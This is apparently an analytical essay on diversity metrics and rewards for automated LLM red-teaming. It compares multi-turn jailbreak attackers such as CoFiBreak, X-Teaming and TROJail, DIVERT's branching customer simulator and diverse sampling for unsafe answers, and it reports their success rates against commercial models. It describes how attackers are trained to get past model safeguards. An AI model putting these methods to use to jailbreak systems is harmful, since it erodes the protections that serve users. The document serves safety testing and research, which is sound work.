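X-Teaming's plans scored 0.702, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn attacker. For the messages the two systems sent, the scores were 0.466 and 0.288. X-Teaming's lead was 0.424 for plans but only 0.178 for messages, which is a reason not to judge how varied conversations are by their plans. One plan might make the kettle customer a nurse on night shifts and another a retired teacher, and both customers could still ask for the refund in nearly the same words. The fall from 0.702 to 0.466 doesn't measure a loss of variety, because plans and messages are different kinds of text.

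Song and colleagues, who built CoFiBreak, also use a measure that ignores wording. A language model labels each attacker message with any of seven strategies, or with none, and must quote the words that justify each label. A program then converts the labels into a share for each strategy, so a five-turn conversation that uses one strategy once and another four times has shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

To measure how much a group of $n$ conversations differs in strategy, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

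$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_i$ lists each strategy's share in conversation $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these lists. The entropy $H$ is 0 when only one strategy is used and highest when all strategies have equal shares. The first term measures how mixed the group is overall, and the second removes the mixing within each conversation. If every conversation uses the same mix, the result is 0.

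### Where the measures disagree

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose each kettle conversation has two customer messages, each about either the promised refund or the courier. The two kinds of message have embeddings at right angles and count as separate strategies. For the whole-text column, we average the embeddings of a conversation's messages to get the conversation's embedding, and we use the ordinary average over pairs.

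| The two conversations | Same turn (TROJail) | Within a conversation (SEMA-Auto) | Whole text | Strategy shares (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, courier / promise, courier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise, courier / courier, promise | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise, promise / courier, courier | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the simulator repeats one varied script, so it scores well on the within-conversation measure and 0 on all the others. In the second row, the order is reversed, and only the same-turn measure shows a difference between the conversations. A real embedding model is somewhat sensitive to order, so the whole-text score would probably be slightly above 0. No single measure gives the three rows three different scores.

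Whether the second row should count as variety depends on the target. If mentioning the courier first makes the target check the delivery record before it considers the promise, the order matters. If the target reaches the same decision by the same steps either way, the same-turn score rewards a difference that doesn't help the tester.

Real attackers can produce a pattern close to the first row. On HarmBench, Song and colleagues gave SEMA, the predecessor of SEMA-Auto, a same-turn score of 0.122, the lowest of seven multi-turn attackers. X-Teaming scored 0.248. But when they labelled conversations with a much longer list of 397 strategies, SEMA's contained an average of 2.67 different strategies and X-Teaming's only 1.56. SEMA seems to vary its approach within a conversation and then reuse much of the script in the next. Length explains part of the difference in strategies, because X-Teaming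 was limited to three turns in this comparison and SEMA's conversations can have up to seven.

The same formula can rank attackers differently depending on how it is applied. Song and colleagues applied TROJail's formula to ten attackers in four ways, comparing conversations with the same goal or pooling all goals, and leaving the goal in the embeddings or removing it. On HarmBench, three different attackers came first in at least one version. CoFiBreak came second in three versions and seventh in the fourth, which pooled all goals and left them in the embeddings. Song and colleagues recommend removing the goal, for the reasons given earlier, and use the pooled version with the goal removed for their main results. That choice is sensible, but the resulting ranking measures something different from one that compares repeated attempts at the same goal.

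### Scores from different papers

The formulas also have different scales. Suppose ten conversations have the same average cosine similarity whether a program compares them turn by turn, within each conversation, or as whole texts.

| Average cosine similarity | TROJail's formula | SEMA-Auto's formula | NEXUS's formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
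| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

A reader who didn't know this could conclude that a NEXUS attacker scoring 0.55 was more varied than a TROJail attacker scoring 0.25. With the printed formula, both attackers could have sent the same ten conversations.

Converting the scores to a common scale helps but may not be enough. ActorAttack and X-Teaming appear in three of the papers, so we can compare their scores. In the following table, we double the scores from TROJail's formula to turn them into ordinary cosine distances, and we assume that Rahman and colleagues' score for messages is also an average cosine distance.

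| Who measured it | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.466 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 0.473 | 0.476 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.269 | 0.495 |

X-Teaming's scores agree fairly well, but ActorAttack's differ so much that it appears either far less varied than X-Teaming or almost exactly as varied, depending on the row. Two of the three rows use the same formula and the same benchmark, HarmBench, so the formula can't explain the difference between those two. The most likely cause is that the researchers ran ActorAttack with different settings. The safest way to compare two attackers is to run both under the same conditions and score all the conversations with one program.

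### Rewarding what the rest of the group neglects

A measure of variety can also be part of an attacker's training. CoFiBreak, the most detailed example, rewards variety first in the attacker's choice of strategy and then in how it carries that strategy out.

During training, the attacker writes 28 conversations for each goal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives this group a single score, which can't serve directly as a reward. Every conversation would receive the same number, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each one, so nothing would remain. Song and colleagues therefore divide the score into a separate contribution from each conversation:

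$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k} \log \bar{p}_k \; - \; \alpha H(p_i)$$

The first term is large when conversation $i$ uses strategies that are rare in the group. The second term penalizes mixing several strategies in one conversation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1, the average of these rewards equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Suppose a group consists of four kettle conversations. In the first two, every labelled message is about the promise. In the third, half are about the promise and half about the courier. In the fourth, all are about the courier. The average shares are 0.625 for the promise and 0.375 for the courier. With natural logarithms, a conversation entirely about the promise gets a reward of −log 0.625 = 0.47, and one entirely about the courier gets −log 0.375 = 0.98.

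| Conversation | Promise / courier | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.3 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 / 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The fourth conversation earns the most in every column. The third conversation's rank depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, it earns less than the two conversations that repeat each other, even though it contains the neglected strategy. Song and colleagues chose 0.3, and at that value it earns slightly more than those two.

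The program then converts these rewards into advantages, as it does with the reward for success. At $\alpha$ = 0.3, the fourth conversation gets an advantage of about 1.7, the third gets −0.43, and the first two get −0.65 each. The program multiplies these advantages by 0.7 and adds them to the advantage for effectiveness.

This reward can only strengthen a strategy that appears in the group. If the attacker uses a strategy in 1% of its conversations, about three-quarters of groups of 28 will not contain it, and training on those groups will not reinforce it. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when training their attacker to decide, before each new message, whether to stop. Once the attacker made the same decision in every conversation in a group, a bonus for the other decision had no effect. They solved this by also training the attacker directly on the correct decision. This is harder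 to do for variety, because somebody would first have to write examples of the missing strategy.

### Penalising near copies

The strategy reward doesn't stop the attacker from using one template for every conversation that follows a given strategy. CoFiBreak's second level addresses this with embeddings. The program joins the attacker's messages from each conversation, embeds the text, removes the part that encodes the goal, and scales the result to length 1. It then computes two rewards:

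$$R_i^{\text{local}} = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad R_i^{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{16} \sum_{u \in N_{16}(v_i)} \cos(v_i, u)$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$. The first reward compares $v_i$ with its closest match in the group. The second compares it with its 16 closest matches in a buffer of conversations from earlier training steps. Using one match for the group and 16 for the buffer suits a small group and a much larger buffer.

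If two conversations in the group have a similarity of 0.98 and neither has a closer match, both earn a local reward of 0.02. This reward therefore penalises the original as well as the copy, whereas a system that compares each new message only with earlier ones penalises just the copy.

The buffer holds conversations about all goals, so it discourages the attacker from reusing a template with a new subject. But it covers only the last 15 training steps. The program also empties it every 20 steps, when it recalculates which directions encode the goal, because the old embeddings are then no longer comparable with new ones. The main training run had 102 steps, so the attacker could return to an early template long after it had left the buffer.

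Song and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training versions without it and comparing the same-turn diversity of those versions on 30 HarmBench goals, with five attempts at each.

| Version | Diversity (TROJail's formula) |
|---|---|
| All rewards | 0.259 |
| Without the strategy reward | 0.235 |
| Without either embedding reward | 0.177 |
| Embedding reward from the group only | 0.223 |
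| Embedding reward from the buffer only | 0.214 |

The embedding rewards make a larger difference than the strategy reward, which is partly to be expected because the test also measures embedding distance. A test that counted strategies might have favoured the strategy reward.

None of these rewards for variety includes the target's replies, so a conversation can receive a high reward even if the target answers exactly as it did in the others. CoFiBreak's attacker also writes all its messages before the conversation starts, so the replies can't influence them.

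TROJail and SEMA-Auto also calculate their scores from the attacker's messages alone, whereas DIVERT's suffix comparison includes the target's side of the conversation. A change in the target's behaviour can still affect the TROJail and SEMA-Auto scores indirectly, because their attackers read each reply before writing the next message.

A tester could fill this gap by applying the same mathematics to the target's tool calls. In the kettle test, a program could record the share of order lookups, delivery checks and refunds in each conversation, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence of those shares. A group of customers with a dozen different excuses would score 0 if the target made the same mix of calls in every conversation.

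### Credit only for attacks that work

An attacker that earns a reward for variety can collect it by writing varied nonsense. CoFiBreak prevents this with a gate. A language model acts as a judge and rates the target's final reply from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the goal ($a$), how much risk it carries ($\kappa$) and how detailed it is ($\delta$). The program combines the ratings into

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, a\, (\kappa + \delta)$$

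and the conversation has to score above 0.45 to receive any credit for variety. With ratings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, a conversation scores 0.48 and passes. If the last rating were 0.4, it would score 0.44 and fail. The program compares conversations only with others that passed, and if fewer than two in a group pass, none of them receives credit for variety.

When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0, the diversity score rose from 0.259 to 0.321, the highest in their tests, but the attacker succeeded far less often. Anyone choosing an attacker by diversity score alone would have picked this less effective one.

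CoFiBreak applies its gate to each conversation separately. DiveR-CT instead applies its threshold to the average of all replies, so a failed attack can still earn a novelty reward.

The gate has a side effect near the threshold. A conversation that fails gets 0 for variety, but one that passes can get a negative value. In the kettle example, the two conversations that repeated each other had an advantage of −0.65, or about −0.45 after weighting. A repetitive conversation that scores 0.46 can therefore end up with a lower total than one that scores 0.44 and fails. This should matter only for borderline conversations, because the reward for effectiveness keeps rising with the score.

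### A simpler reward

CoFiBreak needs a list of strategies, a judge to apply it and an embedding model, and Song and colleagues put the cost of these outside services at about $24 per training run. Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler method in an additional experiment with TROJail, whose standard training has no explicit reward for variety, only a small term that keeps the attacker's word choice from becoming too predictable. They rewarded the attacker for low Self-BLEU and low cosine similarity, and gave the resulting advantage a weight of 0.1.

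| Attacker | Diversity on HarmBench | Diversity on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| TROJail | 0.201 | 0.206 |
| TROJail with the diversity reward | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| X-Teaming | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| ActorAttack | 0.237 | 0.261 |

The score rose by 23% on HarmBench and 21% on StrongREJECT, another list of harmful requests, with little change in the success rate. With this increase, TROJail matched or beat X-Teaming, which writes many different plans in advance.

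But the reward and the test both used cosine similarity, so the attacker was in effect trained for the test. The result shows that a small reward can raise this score without weakening the attack much. The attacker may not have found new approaches, though, because rewording its messages would also have raised the score. Counting its strategies before and after would have helped to show whether it had.

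### Counting filled categories

An archive such as Rainbow Teaming's grid has a built-in measure of variety called coverage, which is the number of filled slots divided by the total number of slots. An attacker that fills 40 of 100 slots has a coverage of 0.4. A related measure, the quality-diversity score, adds up the quality of the best entry in each slot. If only two slots are filled and their best entries score 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 1.4. Another attack in the first slot raises the total only if it scores above 0.9.

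Wang and colleagues' *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, from the same family of methods, trains separate attackers for different strategies, whereas CoFiBreak trains one attacker to use them all.

Whole conversations don't fit neatly into such a grid because one conversation can use several strategies. Song and colleagues therefore count each strategy once for every successful conversation that contains it, and then count how many different strategies an attacker has used in total.

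An attacker that succeeds more often has more chances to add to a total of this kind. To correct for this, the program uses rarefaction, a method from ecology for comparing the number of species in samples of different sizes. It shuffles an attacker's successful conversations 80 times and calculates the average number of different strategies among the first $x$ conversations.

Suppose three kettle conversations end in a wrongful refund, two because of the courier story and one because of the promise. The first conversation in the shuffled order always contributes one strategy. The first two have a one in three chance of both using the courier story, so they contain an average of (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.67 strategies. All three contain two strategies. A tester can use the 1.67 average to compare this simulator fairly with another that had only two successes.

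CoFiBreak's successful attacks on three commercial models used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of the 397 listed strategies as an equal number of successful SEMA attacks. This is better evidence of variety than a higher embedding score, because the list is separate from the seven categories CoFiBreak used in training.

Every count depends on how finely the list divides the strategies. With all 397 categories, CoFiBreak averaged more strategies per conversation than TROJail, 3.07 against 2.91. When Song and colleagues merged the categories into seven groups, TROJail was slightly ahead, with 1.90 against 1.87.

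Using more categories in the training reward didn't reliably increase diversity, either. An attacker trained with 20 categories had a same-turn diversity score of 0.229, compared with 0.259 for one trained with seven.

For the kettle test, the factual claims that a program could use to choose candidates could also serve as the categories. Separate categories for lost and late parcels would raise the count but add little to the test if the target handles both by looking up the same delivery record.

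## Does selecting for difference uncover more failures?

Nakash and colleagues report how many τ-bench tasks the target failed at least once under DIVERT, and how many conversations failed per 100,000 tokens that the target generated. The count of failing tasks cannot fall as a tester adds conversations, so comparing two methods by it means little unless they have the same budget.

The airline domain has 50 tasks. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, as the target, two full rollouts per task exposed failures in 37 of them. Adding eight branches per task raised the count to 44 and used 1.4 million tokens in total. Adding six more full rollouts instead raised it to 41 and used 1.5 million.

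These totals seem to leave out the simulator's tokens, because they come to less than 4,000 per rollout and the target alone generates about that many. Adding the simulator's tokens and DIVERT's own overhead at their average rates brings both methods to about 2.2 million tokens, so the comparison is still fair.

But three extra tasks out of 50 are weak evidence. Suppose the branches exposed every task that the rollouts did, plus three more. If each of those three tasks was equally likely to favour either method, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time.

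The results for other targets help. Each row below pairs two settings with similar costs.

| Target and domain | Full rollouts only | Failing tasks | Rollouts and branches | Failing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, airline (50 tasks) | 8 (1.5M tokens) | 41 | 2 + 8 (1.4M) | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, airline (50) | 8 (1.4M) | 35 | 4 + 4 (1.3M) | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retail (114) | 8 (2.6M) | 75 | 4 + 4 (2.2M) | 87 |
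| Gemini 2.5 Flash, telecom (114) | 6 (1.9M) | 81 | 4 + 4 (2.0M) | 93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, airline (50) | 5 (2.1M) | 41 | 4 + 4 (2.1M) | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, airline (50) | 8 (3.1M) | 45 | 7 + 3 (3.1M) | 44 |

The retail result for Gemini is the most convincing because both methods ran eight conversations per task, and the version with branches found failures in 12 more tasks while using fewer tokens. For Llama in the airline tasks, the advantage disappears at the larger budget, where nearly every task has already failed.

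DIVERT's full tables cover dozens of combinations of rollouts and branches, and more branches almost always go with more failing tasks. However, the combinations seem to share conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had been run separately. With GPT-OSS-120B in the airline tasks, the first branch adds 163,000 or 164,000 tokens whether the task already had one, two, three or four rollouts. Branches generated anew for each combination would be very unlikely to match so closely.

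Nakash and colleagues also used different models as the target and the simulator, trying Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B in each role. The two tables give the same nine counts of failing tasks, although their token totals and error rates differ. One column of counts is probably a copying mistake, so this check adds little evidence.

### Branches don't fail more often

A failure rate per token can rise because more conversations fail or because each conversation is shorter. Multiplying the rate by the token total gives the number of failures. In the airline tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, that comes to about 276 failures in 500 conversations with branches and about 220 in 400 without them, or about 55% in each case.

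DIVERT's failure rate per 100,000 tokens was still higher, at 19.7 against 14.7, because a branch uses fewer tokens by not regenerating the start of the conversation. Replacing the customer's message with an unusual one did not make the target more likely to fail.

With Gemini as the target, each method ran 400 airline conversations and found about 180 failures, but DIVERT's were spread over 38 tasks and the full rollouts' over 35. A tester who has already seen the target wrongly refund the kettle seven times learns little from an eighth refund, and more from a failure in a task that had always gone well. Variety should help find such failures, but it's unclear from these totals whether choosing dissimilar messages caused the wider spread, because DIVERT also picks its junctions and tells the simulator to challenge the target.

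### What the dissimilarity step adds

Nakash and colleagues added these parts one at a time to separate their effects. Every version had 12 conversations per task. The baseline used 12 full rollouts, and the others used eight rollouts and four branches. The results are averages over the three domains, with GPT-OSS-120B as the target.

| Version | Failures per 100,000 target tokens | Failing tasks |
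|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches at chosen junctions, with the ordinary simulator | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with messages written to challenge the target | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, choosing the least similar candidate | 16.2 | 81 |

Choosing junctions gives the largest gain per token, but shorter conversations can explain all of it. In the full tables, a branch used about 20% fewer target tokens than a rollout in the airline and retail tasks and about 55% fewer in telecom. If four of the 12 conversations were that much shorter and failed as often as the rest, the rate would rise from 13.6 to about 15.3, slightly above the measured 15.1.

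Branching with the ordinary simulator also exposed failures in fewer tasks than full rollouts did. As Nakash and colleagues explain, a full rollout gives the simulated customer another chance to open the conversation differently, while a branch keeps everything that happened before the point where it starts.

This was more than offset by telling the simulator to challenge the target, which added an average of five failing tasks per domain, or about 15 of the 278 tasks across the three domains. The dissimilarity step then added an average of one per domain, or about three in total, though the total could be anywhere from one to five because the published averages are rounded.

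The step also added 0.4 failures per 100,000 tokens. Given the token totals in the full tables, that would be about 39 extra failures among 1,112 branches, an increase of 3.5 percentage points. Nakash and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If we treat the branches as independent and assume the conversations stayed the same length, the standard error is about 2 points. The true effect could therefore be zero, although a small benefit is more likely.

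The similarity scores also suggest a small effect, since most of the selected message's distance from the original comes simply from writing a new message. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence for writing challenging messages than for choosing the most dissimilar one.

### Tests made of single prompts

Yoon and colleagues tested the selection rule more directly by changing only the order in which inputs ran. They used 46 prompt templates from two public collections, with pools of up to 1,000 inputs, and GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered them. They ran the random order and each version of the rule 10 or 100 times per task.

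The compression distance produced an average gain of 7.24%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.007) but modest. In a random order, the average failing input comes halfway through the pool. With the compression distance, it came about 46% of the way through, or roughly four places earlier in a pool of 100. The gain reached 34.3% on the best task.

Sentence embeddings gave no significant gain overall, but that result combines two different patterns. The published scores, averaged for each collection, are shown below. A higher score means failures appear earlier.

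| Collection | Random order | Compression distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (26 tasks, mostly reasoning puzzles) | 49.9 | 54.7 | 48.5 |
| Public Pool of Prompts (20 tasks, mostly ordinary text) | 49.9 | 52.1 | 52.3 |

On ordinary text, the embeddings did as well as the compressor. They did badly on some of the puzzles, such as counting objects in a list, where they scored 26.1. Yoon and colleagues suggest that an embedding of meaning represents such inputs poorly, and one of the tasks consists only of strings of brackets. A customer's message is more like ordinary text than like these puzzles, so the overall result may understate how well DIVERT's measure works. Even on ordinary text, the gain was only about two points and came largely from a few tasks, including sorting descriptions into categories and one on Amazon reviews.

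Yoon and colleagues also compared the target's answers to 50 selected inputs. The embedding rule produced 4.8% more distinct words than random selection, a highly significant difference, but it did not reveal failures earlier overall. A tester who looked only at the variety of the answers could easily have concluded that the rule was working.

Leaving failed inputs out of the comparison slightly improved the results for every measure. With the compression distance, the average improvement was just under 1% and the largest was 9.32%. With embeddings, 28 of the 46 tasks improved. The gains were small but statistically significant (p = 0.007 and p = 0.005), and the change adds no computation because it reduces the number of comparisons.

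### Is it worth the comparisons?

Software testers have argued for years about whether choosing dissimilar inputs uncovers more failures. Yoon and colleagues cite Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand's 2011 critique, "Adaptive random testing: An illusion of effectiveness?", for its objection to the fast-growing number of distance calculations. If a test takes almost no time, a tester could spend the same computing time on many more random inputs, some of which might fail sooner than the carefully chosen ones.

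The reply is that selection time is negligible when tests are slow, because a computer can do the calculations while it waits for the next result. Yoon and colleagues' program took 67 seconds to select 500 inputs from a pool of 1,000 with the compression distance, or about an eighth of a second per input. A language model often takes longer than that to answer a single prompt, and testers usually run the prompt several times to check whether the answer is stable.

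Selection can still be slow, depending on the method. One alternative searches the whole pool at once for the most varied subset. It improved the score by 7.0%, about the same as the simpler rule, but took 1,648 seconds to select 500 inputs.

For conversations, the reply to the original objection seems right. The objection's underlying point still applies, because a method that selects its tests has to beat the alternatives the tester could have run on the same budget. In DIVERT, comparing messages takes almost no compute, and the relevant budget is the target's tokens. More generally, a method that discards most of what it generates should be compared with a simpler method that keeps everything.

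### More responses or more varied responses?

Testers can also select among the target's responses. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) kept each harmful request fixed and sampled many answers to it. They counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was unsafe.

More samples help even without any selection. If each answer has an independent chance $\rho$ of being unsafe, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer in $N$ samples is

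$$1 - (1 - \rho)^N.$$

When $\rho$ is 1%, the chance is 15% for 16 samples and 47% for 64. Hajra and colleagues then compared plain sampling with their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling, which starts with 1,024 short, unfinished answers. In stages, it keeps and extends those that are fairly probable and far apart in meaning, and discards the rest. The attack success rates below are averages over four open-weight models and four lists of harmful requests.

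| Finished answers | Plain sampling | Diverse selection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | not tested |

Increasing the number of plain samples from 16 to 64 raises the rate by 0.25, which is the effect of sample count alone. If every request had the same $\rho$, the formula would give a larger increase, from 0.45 to 0.91. Some requests evidently produce unsafe answers easily and others almost never, so most of the extra samples go to requests that have already failed or are very unlikely to fail.

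At a fixed number of finished answers, diverse selection adds 0.38 for 16 answers and 0.26 for 64. Some of this gain still comes from generating more candidates, because the method looks at the beginnings of 1,024 answers. A full answer in the main experiments had up to 512 tokens. Across all stages, the version that ends with 16 answers generates as many tokens as 184 full answers, and the version that ends with 64 generates as many as 208.

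Hajra and colleagues don't report plain sampling at 184 or 208 samples. A straight line between the results for 64 and 1,024 samples, on a scale where each doubling counts equally, gives rates of about 0.80 and 0.81. The true values are probably higher, since such curves tend to flatten as they approach 1. So for the same number of generated tokens, diverse selection has almost no advantage when it keeps 16 answers, and an advantage of perhaps 0.15 or less when it keeps 64.

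Selection compares better when checking answers is expensive, as when people are paid to read them, because they have 16 to read instead of 184. Longer answers also favour selection because the unfinished ones take up a smaller share of the time. On one model, the version with 64 answers took 29% as long as generating 1,024 full samples when answers had 512 tokens, and about 8% as long when they had 4,096.

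The cleanest evidence that diversity itself matters comes from a smaller test, on one model and one list of requests. Hajra and colleagues fixed the number of answers at every stage and varied the weight given to distance when choosing which to keep. Success rose with the weight and then levelled off. Neither the number of answers nor the compute they required can explain that rise.

The kind of difference matters too. Diverse Beam Search, an older method that pushes answers apart word by word, achieved 0.43 with 16 answers and 0.61 with 64, slightly worse than plain sampling. An empty answer differs from the others but is useless to a tester. When Hajra and colleagues raised the method's penalty for similarity from 1 to 64 on one model, the average number of non-empty answers fell from about 22 to 11. The success rate also fell slightly.

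Selecting for difference in meaning works well here because most of a safety-trained model's answers to a harmful request are refusals, and refusals resemble one another. An answer unlike the others is therefore usually not a refusal. This advantage may not carry over to customer messages. In the kettle test, there is no similar reason to expect the messages that cause a wrongful refund to differ in meaning from the rest. A successful message might be a common one with a small change, such as a different delivery date.

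The target's replies are a better place to measure difference, because a reply that grants the refund probably reads quite differently from one that declines it. A tester could start several branches, let the target reply once in each, and continue those whose replies differed most. This would take more computation than comparing customer messages, but it would select branches based on what the target did.

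Diverse failures may also be more useful for making a model safer. Hajra and colleagues collected unsafe answers with each method and trained a model to avoid them. Training lowered the attack success rate from 0.75 to 0.36 with answers from plain sampling, 0.41 with answers from Diverse Beam Search and 0.24 with answers from their own method. Their method also tended to supply more unsafe answers, so the result may reflect the number of answers as well as their variety.

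### Variety can come at the expense of success

An attacker rewarded for being different may give up attacks that work. Song and colleagues trained versions of CoFiBreak without particular parts, and the results show the size of this trade-off. Each version made five attempts at each of 30 goals.

| Version | Diversity | ASR@1 | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0.2594 | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Without the effectiveness gate | 0.3214 | 41.3% | 86.7% |
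| Without the strategy reward | 0.2350 | 57.3% | 90.0% |
| Without either embedding reward | 0.1770 | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Without removing the goal from the embeddings | 0.2201 | 70.7% | 100% |

The gate gives credit for variety only to attacks that work. Without it, diversity is about a quarter higher, but a single attempt is much less likely to succeed. The loss is far smaller over five attempts, at two goals out of 30.

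The gap between ASR@1 and ASR@5 can widen in this way because varied attempts tend to fail on different goals. Suppose one attacker has a single trick that always works on half the goals and never on the rest. Its ASR@1 and ASR@5 are both 50%. Another attacker tries a new idea each time, and every idea has an independent 50% chance of working. Its ASR@1 is also 50%, so testing one attempt per goal would not distinguish the two attackers, but its ASR@5 is 97%.

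The other rows give mixed evidence on whether variety during training helps the attacker find better attacks. Removing the strategy reward or both embedding rewards lowered ASR@1 by 7 to 9 points, but the version that left the goal in the embeddings was less varied than the full version and succeeded more often. With 150 attempts per version, the standard error of a difference in ASR@1 is at least 5 points, so only the drop from removing the gate is clearly larger than chance.

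Changing the weight of all the diversity rewards together gave similar results. ASR@5 was 100% at a low weight, 93.3% at the weight Song and colleagues chose, and 73.3% at about twice that weight.

Comparing CoFiBreak with SEMA, an earlier attacker rewarded only for success, suggests where variety helps. CoFiBreak uses SEMA's reward for effectiveness, so the two are fairly comparable, though they may differ in more than the diversity rewards. Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak against Llama 3.1 8B, then tried the same attacks on models it had not trained against. The table gives the share of goals on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

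| Target | Goals | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HarmBench | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AdvBench | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | HarmBench | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | AdvBench | 26.9% | 20.0% |

Against the familiar target, SEMA already succeeds on almost every goal, so variety can add little. On Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak succeeds on two to three times as many goals as SEMA. An attacker that has narrowed to what works on one model has fewer alternatives to try on another. The last row is an exception, so CoFiBreak's advantage may not be general.

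A high diversity score does not guarantee success either. On HarmBench, TROJail had the highest diversity score of the ten attackers, slightly above CoFiBreak's, but it succeeded on only 15.1% of the goals against Claude Opus 4.6.

### A reward that sometimes ruins the attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports a similar benefit when the attacker, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, is tested on goals absent from its training. In one configuration, adding the diversity reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the new ones. The successful attacks were also more varied, even compared with those of the untrained model.

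The reward worked much worse in the configuration that had performed best without it. Training collapsed, and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals. The paper calls the collapse inexplicable and suggests that other settings might prevent it.

One possible cause is that the two rewards had equal weight. According to the paper's appendix, a successful attack in these runs earned 0.2 and a failed but properly written one earned 0. Lowering average similarity from 0.6 to 0.3 would then add more reward than a successful attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because the configuration that benefited used the same values, but it makes a gate like CoFiBreak's look attractive.

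Among attackers trained without a diversity reward, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. The untrained model was slightly more varied than the best of them but succeeded far less often, averaging 33.9% on familiar goals compared with 85% for the best trained version. A tester who chose the untrained model for its variety would have found fewer failures.

### Ordinary randomness as a competitor

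Deliberate variety also has to uncover more failures than the variety that comes from rerunning the same attacker. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a framework for exchanging the parts of existing multi-turn attackers and used it to compare two ways of exploring. Crescendo kept the same overall strategy in every run and relied on random sampling to vary its messages, while X-Teaming wrote a list of different strategies in advance and used a new one in each run. Both had the same rules for revising messages and for deciding when to give up.

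Crescendo succeeded on many goals within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly as it worked through its list, and the two eventually reached similar success rates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need an explicit list to explore varied conversations.

The experiment doesn't isolate variety, because the attackers also wrote their messages differently. In a separate test of individual parts, Zhang and colleagues found that Crescendo's way of writing messages was the most effective of those they tried. Its early lead may just come from better messages. If so, X-Teaming's list could still be useful, with the weaker messages hiding its benefit. Crescendo also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, compared with 0.7 for DIVERT's simulator, so its runs may have varied more than an ordinary simulator's would.

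Zhang and colleagues also tested the attackers under a generous budget and a tight one, which allowed at most ten exchanges with the target and no restarts after a failure. Under the tight budget, Crescendo's success rate changed by no more than 5 percentage points, while X-Teaming's fell by 16 to 31, depending on the target. Another attacker that switches between generated strategies lost up to 36 points. A list of strategies helps these two attackers little when they can't start over with the next one.

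The same caution applies to the choice of judge. When Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed, one attacker's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and X-Teaming's fell from 87.9% to 72.6%. If two studies used different judges, differences this large could easily hide the effect of variety or be mistaken for it.

A better test would keep the message writer, budget and judge the same, and compare runs that all use one strategy with runs that each use a new one.

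## Do dissimilar messages stay on task, and what does their failure rate mean?

A tester can learn something about the target from a failing branch only if the simulated customer was still pursuing the task. But when the program picks the least similar candidate, it favors messages that leave the task.

Suppose the program has three candidates to replace the kettle customer's answer that she never uses it, with these invented similarities to the original:

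- "It's still sealed in its box": 0.80
- "Somebody on the phone promised me a refund": 0.62
- "Never mind the kettle, please send my other order to my sister's address": 0.30

The program selects the third candidate. The target correctly changes the address, and the conversation ends. The program that marks the result then compares the final database with the one expected for the kettle task and records a failure because the address is different. By selecting the off-task message, the first program has passed over two useful candidates and added a false failure to the count.

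Writing more candidates makes the selected message more likely to be off task. If 10% of candidates are off task and the selector always picks an off-task candidate when there is one, the selected message is off task 27% of the time with three candidates and 65% with ten.

A candidate can also keep the customer's goal but change the correct outcome. If she says the kettle has stopped working, a refund might be right, but the expected database still contains none. The message is worth testing, but the tester has to work out a new expected result first. The courier story doesn't have this problem because the delivery record contradicts it.

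### How DIVERT guards against drift

To keep messages on task, DIVERT relies on its prompt, which asks for the same intent. Nakash and colleagues write that the model generating the candidate messages also receives the task's purpose and the customer's backstory, but their published prompt has slots only for the turn number, the reason for changing that turn and the conversation.

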